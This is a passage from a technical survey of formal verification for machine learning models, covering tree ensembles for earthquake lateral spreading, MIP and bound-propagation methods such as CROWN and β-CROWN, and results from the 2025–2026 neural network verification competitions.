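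*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applies exact checking to models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a free face, such as a riverbank. One small example has two trees. For groundwater at least 2.5 metres deep, the first tree outputs −0.1 if the peak ground acceleration is below 0.42 g and 0.05 otherwise. The second outputs 0.2 within 1 kilometre of the free face and −0.3 farther away. The model predicts spreading when the sum of the two outputs is positive. The property to check is that the model never predicts spreading when groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.

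The MIP for this property fixes the test "less than 2.5 metres" at 0 and maximises the sum. The maximum is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which is positive, so the property is false. One counterexample has groundwater at 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 kilometres and an acceleration of 0.45 g.

Kumar used Z3, an SMT solver, instead of a MIP solver. Z3 decides whether any input satisfies a formula that combines logic with arithmetic. Kumar encoded each tree as a nested if-then-else expression. The answer is as exact as a MIP solver's, but any counterexample Z3 returns is not necessarily the worst one.

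The models learned from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using groundwater depth, distance to the free face, slope and peak acceleration. Kumar wrote four rules by hand:

- Deep water: the model must not predict spreading if groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- Shaking: stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- Far and weak: the model must not predict spreading more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face with acceleration below 0.35 g.
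- Flat ground: the "far and weak" rule must hold at least where the slope is below 0.1 per cent.

The main model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees with 2,380 leaves. The study also tested explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up values from lookup tables for single features and pairs of features. Some versions had monotone constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises.

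| Model | Test accuracy | Deep water | Shaking | Far and weak | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, three features monotone | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, shaking monotone | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, all four features monotone | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

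XGBoost broke the "far and weak" rule at 2.501 kilometres, with a predicted probability of 54 per cent, in a strip only about 5 metres wide. A grid search over 1.6 billion points took 184 seconds and missed this violation, while the solver found it in 0.19 seconds. An engineer might reasonably ignore such a narrow strip, but not every violation was marginal. With groundwater at 5.65 metres, the same model predicted spreading with 91 per cent confidence.

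Monotone constraints fixed the shaking rule but not the deep-water rule, because they control the direction of a feature's effect, not the level of the output. Deeper groundwater always lowered the risk in the constrained XGBoost model, but not by enough to outweigh the effect of a free face 11 metres away. Even the EBM with all four constraints broke the deep-water rule, with a probability of 50.3 per cent at a depth of 5.003 metres.

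If a model is monotone in every feature, three of the four rules can be checked without a solver. The highest risk in the "far and weak" region is then at the corner with the shallowest groundwater, the steepest slope, a distance just over 2.5 kilometres and an acceleration just under 0.35 g. One prediction at that corner shows whether the rule holds, and the same method works for the deep water and flat ground rules.

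The shaking rule is harder to check because it compares two inputs. The solver took 480 seconds to check it using two copies of the constrained XGBoost model. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output ever falls as shaking increases, neither does their sum, so the rule holds. A tree that fails doesn't disprove the rule, because the other trees may compensate for it.

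The loss of accuracy raises doubts about how well the rules fit the data. Making the EBM monotone in shaking alone lowered its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, or about 140 of the 1,459 test sites. Kumar links the violations to regions with little data, but such regions can hardly account for so many sites. Acceleration may be a proxy for something the four features omit, such as soil type. Monotone constraints do not always reduce performance this much. In models of credit default, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found only modest losses in the ability to rank borrowers by risk.

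The "far and weak" rule has little direct support in the data because only four training sites fall in its region. None of them spread, but with so few sites the rule's failure rate could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The rule rests on physical reasoning, and Kumar says its thresholds need recalibrating for other places.

### When the solver does not finish

When an exact check fails to reach an answer, it has usually timed out. The solver still reports a lower bound on the margin and the smallest real margin it has found. If the bound is −0.3 and the smallest margin is 0.1, the property is undecided, and more time may settle it either way. Kaulen and colleagues' competition rules give such a result no points, the same as a crash. A practitioner should likewise record it as undecided, not as a pass.

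Undecided cases are also more likely to be violations than the settled ones suggest. For the 5×50 network, LayerABS settled 87 of 100 images, and 12 of those had counterexamples. Its first two stages can only prove properties, so they leave all the violations for the last stage. That stage received 34 images. It proved 14, refuted 12 and left eight undecided, so nearly half of the hard images it settled had counterexamples.

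The number of unstable neurons, the sizes of l and u, and the minimum of the first relaxation help to diagnose a timeout. If interval arithmetic gave wide bounds for the later layers, solving linear programs may tighten them enough to make many neurons stable. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines MIP with tight bounds from a faster method, but only for smaller networks.

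If the bounds are already tight, the practitioner can split the input region. Splitting the toy network's region at x = 0 makes the dog neuron inactive on one side and active on the other. The animal neuron's binary variable was already unnecessary, so two linear programs, one for each side, prove the property, with minimum margins of 0.2 and 0.7. With thousands of pixels, no single split helps this much, and the solver may only be able to decide the property on a smaller region around each photo.

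An exact solver sometimes times out on a property that another method can prove. On the network with one layer of 500 neurons, an incomplete verifier designed for networks trained that way certified 372 images on which Tjeng and colleagues' solver had run out of time. It can therefore help to run a faster sound check first.

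## Checking the property with bound propagation

A MIP solver searches for the smallest margin. Bound propagation computes a number that the margin cannot fall below, which takes some matrix arithmetic and no solver. If that number is zero or more, the property holds. The methods below differ in how close the number comes to the true minimum, and the closer ones take more work. They can all be worked by hand on the two-neuron network from the exact check,

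dog = ReLU(x) and animal = ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.2, with x between −1 and 1.

The property is that the margin, animal − dog, is never negative. The MIP has already shown that its true minimum is 0.2.

### Interval bounds

With interval arithmetic, dog runs from 0 to 1, since x runs from −1 to 1. The input to the other ReLU runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so its output runs from 0 to 1.5 and animal from 0.2 to 1.7. The margin is therefore at least

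0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

This subtracts the highest dog score from the lowest animal score, but no single input produces both. The animal score is 0.2 only when x is −0.5 or less, and the dog score reaches 1 only when x is 1. An interval gives the range of a value but not which inputs produce each end of it.

### Two lines for each ReLU

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps the connection to the input. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

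α·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The relaxed MIP uses the same upper line. For the lower line, CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

Dog enters the margin with a minus sign, so it needs the upper line. With l = −1 and u = 1, that line is 0.5x + 0.5. Animal enters with a plus sign and needs the lower line. Its ReLU has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so α is 1 and the line is x + 0.5. Substituting both lines gives

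margin ≥ (x + 0.5) + 0.2 − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −0.3.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear expression can be minimized over a box without a solver, by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest. The lines require l and u for every hidden neuron, so CROWN first bounds those neurons in the same way. With m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about a minute on one CPU core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

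CROWN also improves the bounds on hidden neurons. In the exact check, interval arithmetic wrongly made one second-layer neuron look unstable. CROWN finds the same lower bound of 0.5 for that neuron as bound tightening did, but without solving the two linear programs.

The choice of lower line affects how large a pixel change the method can certify. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified changes 21 per cent larger than those certified by an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope. Their method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which the linear constraints of a MIP can only approximate.

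### Adjusting the slope

CROWN's rule for α considers each neuron by itself and ignores the rest of the margin. If α stays free for the animal neuron, the bound becomes

margin ≥ α(x + 0.5) + 0.2 − (0.5x + 0.5) = (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.3.

Over the whole region, the term with x has a minimum of −|α − 0.5|. A slope of α = 0 gives a bound with a minimum of −0.8, and α = 1 gives −0.3. At α = 0.5, the x term disappears and the bound is −0.05 for every input, which is the highest minimum any slope can give.

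*Fast and Complete* (2020) uses gradient steps to tighten the bounds of a large network in this way, a method called α-CROWN. If the steps stop before they converge, the bounds are looser but still sound, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

The relaxed MIP also had a minimum of −0.05. The two results match because, as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's optimum if both methods use the same l and u. Propagation can also give a tighter bound than the linear program, because the verifier can adjust the slopes that l and u depend on, while the linear program takes l and u as fixed.

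### Why a negative bound means "unknown"

The property is true even though the three bounds so far are −0.8, −0.3 and −0.05. As with the relaxed MIP, a negative lower bound is consistent with any higher margin, including 0.2. The three numbers measure how loose each method is, not how badly the network behaves.

The point where the bound is lowest is still worth testing. CROWN's minimum is at x = −1, where the network gives a dog score of 0, an animal score of 0.2 and a margin of 0.2, so the point is not a counterexample. With the earlier constant of −0.1, CROWN would give −0.6 at the same point, and the real margin would be −0.1, making it a counterexample.

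A false alarm isn't evidence that the property is true, either. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a small network whose first bound is −2.1 and whose candidate counterexample is spurious. After two rounds of splitting, two cases have a bound of 0.4 and are proved. A third has a bound of −0.3 and another false alarm, and a fourth has a bound of −1.4 and a real counterexample, which shows that the property is false.

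### Rules that link several outputs

Most mined constraints relate several outputs. The extra layer z = A·f(x) − b, described earlier, turns each constraint into a single output, and the two-neuron network shows how much looser CROWN's bound is without it. CROWN's lower line for animal is x + 0.7, with a minimum of −0.3, and its upper line for dog has a maximum of 1. Subtracting that maximum from that minimum gives −1.3, a looser bound than plain intervals give. The bound of −0.3 on the difference came from subtracting the lines first and then minimising. The main formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper bounds the two outputs separately, but they recommend in a footnote putting the difference into the last layer for a tighter result.

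Tighter bounds on the individual outputs cannot solve this problem. Suppose a network's outputs are x and 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, and the mined equality requires them to add up to 1. Each output's exact range is 0 to 1, so separate bounds allow any sum from 0 to 2, while bounding the sum directly gives exactly 1. The range allowed by separate bounds can become even wider when the constraint includes more outputs.

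Label rules need a slightly different combination. A counterexample to "dog requires animal" has a dog score of at least 0.5 and an animal score of at most 0.5. For such an input, the expression

2(0.5 − dog) + (animal − 0.5)

cannot be positive. CROWN's lines show that its first part is at least −x and its second part at least x + 0.2, so the total is at least 0.2 for every input. No counterexample exists, and the label rule is proved without any splitting. Equal weights would have turned the expression into animal − dog, whose best bound is −0.05. Any non-negative weights are sound, so a verifier can tune them along with the slopes.

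### Splitting the region

To prove the stricter score condition, the verifier has to split the problem. The split at x = 0 that served the MIP works here too. On the right half both ReLUs are active, so the bound equals the exact margin of 0.7. On the left half dog is 0 and only the animal neuron is unstable, with an input from −0.5 to 0.5. A lower line with slope α gives

margin ≥ α(x + 0.5) + 0.2,

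which is at least 0.2 − 0.5α. The best slope is 0 and gives 0.2. Both halves are positive, so the property holds.

| Method | Whole region | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| CROWN with its standard slope | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| α-CROWN | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| True minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On the left half, u and −l are equal, so CROWN's standard rule picks a slope of 1 and misses a proof that plain intervals find. On the right half, only CROWN finds a proof. Both methods give valid bounds, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

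The choice of which neuron to split matters. According to Wang and colleagues, a common rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound. A later rule, FSB, computes the bounds for the best few candidates and picks the split with the best bound.

Splitting usually raises the bound, but not always, because the verifier chooses new slopes for each case. Ren, Zhang and colleagues measured this on five networks in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), using α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines slope optimisation with the split conditions described next. The bound held steady or rose in 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the steps from a case to one of its subcases. Their method therefore splits several neurons at once and backtracks if it has split more than necessary, which cut average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent.

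### Carrying split conditions into the bounds

The split at x = 0 was easy because it cut the input region into two smaller intervals. The input to a neuron deeper in a network depends on many variables, so splitting that neuron can require a condition such as 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 ≥ 0, which cuts a corner off the input box and leaves a region that is not a box. Plain CROWN can treat the split ReLU as exact, but it still minimises over the whole box, including inputs that violate the condition.

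The toy network shows the effect if the verifier splits the animal neuron without changing the box. On the active side, x + 0.5 ≥ 0 and animal is exactly x + 0.7. The line for dog is unchanged, so the bound is again 0.5x + 0.2. Its minimum is −0.3 at x = −1, which is outside the active case because it violates x + 0.5 ≥ 0.

β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the condition from the bound:

margin ≥ 0.5x + 0.2 − β(x + 0.5), for any β ≥ 0.

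The inequality remains valid for every input in the case because x + 0.5 is zero or more there, so subtracting β(x + 0.5) never raises the right-hand side. Outside the case, x + 0.5 is negative, so the subtraction raises the right-hand side and the minimum is less likely to fall there. At β = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound rises from −0.3 to −0.05. The verifier tunes β and the slopes together by gradient steps.

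The result is no better than the one α-CROWN got without a split, because the looseness comes from the dog neuron. But the condition also limits that neuron's range. When x is at least −0.5, the dog neuron's upper line becomes (2x + 1)/3, and the bound with β = 1/3 is then 0.2, which proves the case. β-CROWN can update hidden ranges this way, but doing so for every neuron after every split takes a lot of computation.

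The multipliers also remove impossible cases. Suppose the verifier makes dog active and animal inactive, which requires x ≥ 0 and x < −0.5. The margin in this case is 0.2 − x, so plain CROWN reports −0.8. Both neurons are already split and nothing is left to try. Adding the animal condition with a multiplier of 1 gives

0.2 − x + (x + 0.5) = 0.7,

which settles the case. Raising the multipliers on both conditions together pushes the bound up without limit, a sign that no input satisfies them. This is why β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete, as Wang and colleagues prove, while plain CROWN with branch and bound needs a linear program to detect such cases.

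### Why the computation suits GPUs

The cases in the search share the same weight matrices and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can bound a large batch of them with one series of matrix multiplications. A linear programming solver is hard to batch like this because it works through a sequence of dependent steps for each case.

The figures below are averages over 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per property.

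| Method | How it bounds each case | Time | Timed out | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear program | 2,368 s | 36% | 1,021 |
| *Fast and Complete* | CROWN-type bounds without split conditions | 695 s | 17% | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN, neurons chosen by BaBSR | Bounds with split conditions | 226 s | 6% | 509,609 |
| β-CROWN, neurons chosen by FSB | Bounds with split conditions | 118 s | 3% | 208,018 |

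The version with linear programs examined about one branch every two seconds, and β-CROWN with FSB about 1,760 per second. The advantage comes from this speed, since β-CROWN explored far more branches. (Wang and colleagues took the first two rows from earlier publications, so part of the difference may be due to hardware.)

*Closing the Loop* extends the same approach beyond a single network. It puts a neural controller and the physical system it controls into one graph, repeated for each time step, and propagates bounds through the whole graph. This preserves the links between time steps, much as bounding a difference directly preserves the link between two outputs.

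### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Without splitting, neither α-CROWN nor the relaxed MIP could raise the bound above −0.05 on the toy network. Both treat each ReLU separately and use only the range of its input. In 2019 it was unclear how much this restriction loosened the bounds on real networks, because verifiers rarely solved the relaxed problem to the optimum. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) did so for a range of MNIST and CIFAR networks, using more than 22 CPU-years. The exact optimum closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. They concluded that the relaxation itself limited the bounds and that better optimisation would not help much.

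The barrier applies to a single relaxation of the whole region. Splitting avoids this limit because each split replaces a relaxed ReLU with an exact one. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN-type bounds verified 15.8 per cent of 1,000 images, and β-CROWN with splitting verified 72.7 per cent, taking an average of 7 seconds per image. Attacks show that no sound verifier could exceed 73.2 per cent.

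Verifiers can also get past the barrier by using more information about each neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single ReLU by using the separate variables in its weighted sum, as the inequalities z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ x₂ did in the earlier MIP example. Its fast propagation algorithm gave better results than the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

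### Bounds on several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that link different ReLUs. The toy network has two ReLU outputs, d (for dog) and h (for animal), and d is never active alone. If both are active, h − d is 0.5. If only h is active, d is 0 and h is at least 0. If neither is active, both are 0. So h ≥ d for every input, and adding this one inequality closes the entire gap by showing that the margin, h + 0.2 − d, is at least 0.2.

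Finding it meant going through every on-and-off combination, which verifiers are designed to avoid. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, limit the number of combinations by choosing only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. They choose the neurons whose relaxation seems to loosen the output bounds most, using a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits. For each group, their method bounds several sums and differences of the ReLUs' relaxation errors. It computes each bound for every on-and-off combination and keeps the weakest, so the inequality holds whichever combination occurs. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the neurons' ranges. In their worked example, this raises the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1, which completes the proof.

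They added the method to the verifier Marabou and ran it only once per query, before any splitting. The comparison used 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, with a time limit of 14,100 seconds per query.

| Initial bounds in Marabou | Queries solved | Average time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron | 202 | 751 s |
| Multi-neuron, selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Multi-neuron, nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

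Most of the gain comes from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On another network, selection solved 29 queries, while using nearly all the neurons solved 36. The evidence from the 344 queries is also limited, because four of the six networks were tested with 36 queries each, all about the same image, and the experiment did not include a GPU verifier such as β-CROWN.

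### Shrinking the region

CROWN's bound on the toy network, 0.5x + 0.2, is nonnegative for every x of −0.4 or more, which proves the property there. Only the inputs from −1 to −0.4 need to be checked again. On that smaller region, dog is always 0 and the animal neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 0.1. CROWN's standard rule then gives a slope of 0 and a bound of 0.2, which completes the proof without splitting any neuron.

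*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) builds this into branch and bound. Its constraints take almost no extra computation, because they come from linear bounds that bound propagation has already computed. A bound on the final output separates the inputs for which the property is still unproved from the rest, and a bound on a split neuron turns the split condition into a condition on the inputs. The verifier uses these constraints in one of two ways.

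Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the inputs still in question. A formula gives each new side, and the verifier can then update every neuron's range from its stored lines. For a network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues report that this update takes 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for propagating the bounds again.

Some constraints cut the region without shrinking its box. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 still lets each variable reach either end of its range. The box therefore still gives a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ an upper limit of 2. Complete clipping lowers this limit to 1 by applying the constraint directly to the neuron's range, with a multiplier like β. For a single constraint, it finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting a short list of candidate values. With several constraints,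 it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region. Lsnc covers control systems, acasxu is the aircraft collision-avoidance network, and nn4sys covers networks used inside computer systems.

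| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the running time by only 27 per cent, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks. The number of properties verified rose by one on acasxu and did not change on the other two.

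On the hardest problems, complete clipping saved more time than it took. For one stability property of a drone controller, the verifier without clipping ran out of time after three days. It proved the property in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

The method also accepts linear constraints from other sources, so it could use constraints mined from the inputs. In the earlier form with one column per country, the rule that the columns add up to 1 doesn't help relaxed clipping, because each column can still be 0 or 1. Complete clipping can use the rule to tighten the range of every neuron that takes several of the columns as input, without rewriting the network.

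## Choosing between the two kinds of check

A MIP solver and β-CROWN with branch and bound are both complete for ReLU networks, so the choice between them usually depends more on the rule and the network than on completeness. Both run out of time on hard properties, and rounding errors can make a proof reported by either one wrong.

### Rules that favour one method

Rules that count labels favour a MIP. A spanning tree on seven nodes has exactly six edges, and stating this rule with thresholds alone took a list of 136,629 forbidden combinations. A MIP needs only one 0-or-1 variable y for each edge. If f is the network's output for that edge, and f − 0.5 always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the inequalities

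f − 0.5 ≤ u·y and f − 0.5 ≥ l(1 − y)

make y equal to 1 when the edge is switched on and 0 when it is off. A counterexample is then an input for which the y's add up to at least seven or at most five, so two MIPs cover the whole rule.

Bound propagation is better for networks that contain smooth functions, which a MIP can only approximate. The power-flow benchmark ml4acopf is a good test because its properties are constraints on the network's output and its networks compute sines and cosines. In the 2025 verification competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the benchmark's 69 properties and found counterexamples to five. PyRAT, which propagates a different kind of set through the network, proved 36 and found counterexamples to three.

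A step function at the end of a network lets a practitioner use mined inequalities unchanged, but there is little evidence that verifiers can prove properties of networks with step functions. On the competition's traffic-sign networks, which contain step functions throughout, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties and proved none.

Tool support is improving for rules that compare two inputs. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries on the collision-avoidance networks, written only in the newer VNN-LIB format. Ladner and colleagues list several tools that entered this benchmark, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA.

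### What limits the size of the network

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to check. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformer benchmark allows every pixel to change, and its designers had removed the properties that a simple method could prove.

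The benchmark Relusplitter makes networks harder to check without changing what they compute, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. For example, take an active neuron whose input s lies between 0.5 and 2, so that its output is simply s. The expression

ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(1 − s) + 1

also equals s, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A MIP needs two binary variables for this expression and none for the original neuron. On this benchmark α,β-CROWN settled 78 per cent of the properties, although no network had more than 625,000 parameters.

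Bound propagation also needs enough GPU memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests a network whose hidden layer connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 neurons. That layer's weights take up about 4 GB, but CROWN needed up to 26.8 GB to bound a batch of 2,048 inputs.

Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations between two GPUs halved peak memory, but it also meant using interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, which moved a bound by 792 on one six-layer network. Dividing only the stored weights gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. This helps less during branch and bound, when the adjustable slopes use more memory than the weights.

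### Solver-based and GPU tools on the same networks

GPU methods computed bounds far faster than a linear programming solver in both the β-CROWN experiment and the clipping tests by Zhou and colleagues.

The 2025 competition gives a broader comparison, although no entrant relied on a MIP alone. The closest entrant was nnenum, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that solves linear programs on CPUs. The organisers ran it on 64 virtual CPUs and ran α,β-CROWN on a GPU machine that cost the same.

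| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, nnenum | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 139 | 47 | 47 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 39 | 39 | 23 | 23 |
| Sentence safety | 30 | 1,080 | 433 | 340 | 647 | 636 |
| Malware detection | about 4,000 | 150 | 131 | 125 | 19 | 12 |
| Small image classifiers | 784–3,072 | 180 | 22 | 19 | 131 | 4 |
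| Indoor objects | 5,376 | 100 | 94 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Relusplitter | 5–3,000 | 220 | 151 | 22 | 20 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum settled every property on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs. In several of the published timings, nnenum took about 1.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took about 8, including 6 seconds to start up. A GPU verifier such as α,β-CROWN may therefore be slower for a few queries on a small network.

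On the small image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 85 per cent of the properties and nnenum 13 per cent. Almost all of that gap comes from counterexamples, since α,β-CROWN proved 22 properties and nnenum proved 19. A practitioner could close much of the gap by running a gradient-based attack before the verifier. On Relusplitter, the gap is mainly in proofs, which an attack would not help with.

### How the competition scores tools

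In the 2025 competition, a tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and got nothing for a timeout or "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a tool's score only if more than 94 per cent of the guesses are right. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. With 16 benchmarks in the regular track, the highest possible total was 1,600.

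Kaulen and colleagues ranked the tools twice because rounding can decide whether an input counts as a counterexample. The first ranking required the input to break the property with no tolerance when the organisers reran it. The second allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, small tolerance | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance | Place in 2026 |
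|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 | 12 |

(Wrong answers include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply.)

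With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN had or shared the best score on all 16 regular benchmarks, including the 12 that its developers had not proposed. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 properties. Of the other 124, 96 came from two benchmarks of large image classifiers. The developers had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove from both.

The total score can hide a large number of wrong answers, because the organisers count a negative result on a benchmark as zero. SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, so it has no proof when it reports a property as proved. With the tolerance, it gave 403 wrong answers on the sentence-safety benchmark and scored −54,170 points there, but this lowered its total by only 64. Someone choosing a verifier should look at the number of wrong answers before the ranking.

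The scores may also be better than a new user would achieve, because the developers set the parameters of their own tools, and the NNV team chose a different approach for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say it works without tuning, which would help someone who has only one network to check.

In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won again. SuperSimple came ninth. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It finished ahead of the complete verifier nnenum, although nnenum entered only some of the benchmarks. Trying this short sequence first takes little computation.

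### Tools that combine the two

Leading tools now combine MIP with bound propagation. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses α-CROWN to compute the bounds l and u for every neuron, then passes the problem to a MIP solver. Bright, which came seventh in 2026, also passes some cases to a MIP solver during its search. Vibecheck, which came second, combines a MIP solver with optimised slopes and a GPU search.

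The two methods can also share cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra linear inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any answer that matters. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, uses a MIP solver's cuts in bound propagation on a GPU. Each cut gets a multiplier, much like a split condition. But on large networks, the MIP solver may run out of time before it produces any cuts.

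Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid the MIP solver by deriving cuts from cases that the search has already proved. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. Suppose the search proves the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Let z₁ and z₃ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Any counterexample must then satisfy

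z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

The relaxation might have set both variables to 0.3, a combination that no real input produces. Their sum is 0.6, so the cut excludes it. In general, if a proved case makes the neurons in a set P active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

Σ zᵢ over P − Σ zᵢ over N ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. This rules out exactly one on-and-off combination of those neurons. The decoder's stability test used the same kind of inequality to exclude the original answer.

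The BICCOS paper concludes that the two neurons in the example cannot both be inactive, which is slightly too strong. Some inputs may make both inactive, but none of those inputs is a counterexample.

This cut adds nothing to the search that produced it. Every other case in that search reverses at least one of the splits that led to the proved case, so it already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons from the condition. If the property still holds when only neuron 3 has to be inactive, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1. The search can then treat neuron 3 as active in the cases where neuron 1 is active, without splitting it there. BICCOS also runs several shallow searches in advance, since a cut from one search can be useful in another.

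### Proofs of false properties

Wrong proofs are hard to detect because most benchmarks don't include the correct answers. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof looks the same as a valid one. Every property in SoundnessBench has a counterexample deliberately hidden from the usual gradient attacks, so any reported proof indicates a bug. The α,β-CROWN team designed the version used in the competition.

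In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. With the small tolerance, these false proofs brought NeuralSAT's score to −1,500 points and CORA's to −2,700. With no tolerance, both tools earned points for the same proofs, which accounted for all of CORA's 180 points on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN also earned points for counterexamples to those properties, so the organisers rewarded contradictory answers.

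A similar conflict appears among the image classifiers. On one benchmark of 200 properties, NNV reported proofs for 190 and gave no answer on the other ten, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. At least 19 of NNV's proofs therefore conflict with a counterexample. With no tolerance, NNV came first with 1,900 points, but with the small tolerance it received 19 penalties and scored −1,140. One of NNV's methods uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicts.

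A counterexample that is valid only within a tolerance does not strictly refute a proof, because its input may lie just outside the allowed region. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules for 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the region. If the output breaks the property only with an allowed error of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but another tool is not penalised for a proof that contradicts it. Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both earn points, but only when the output is very close to the limit.

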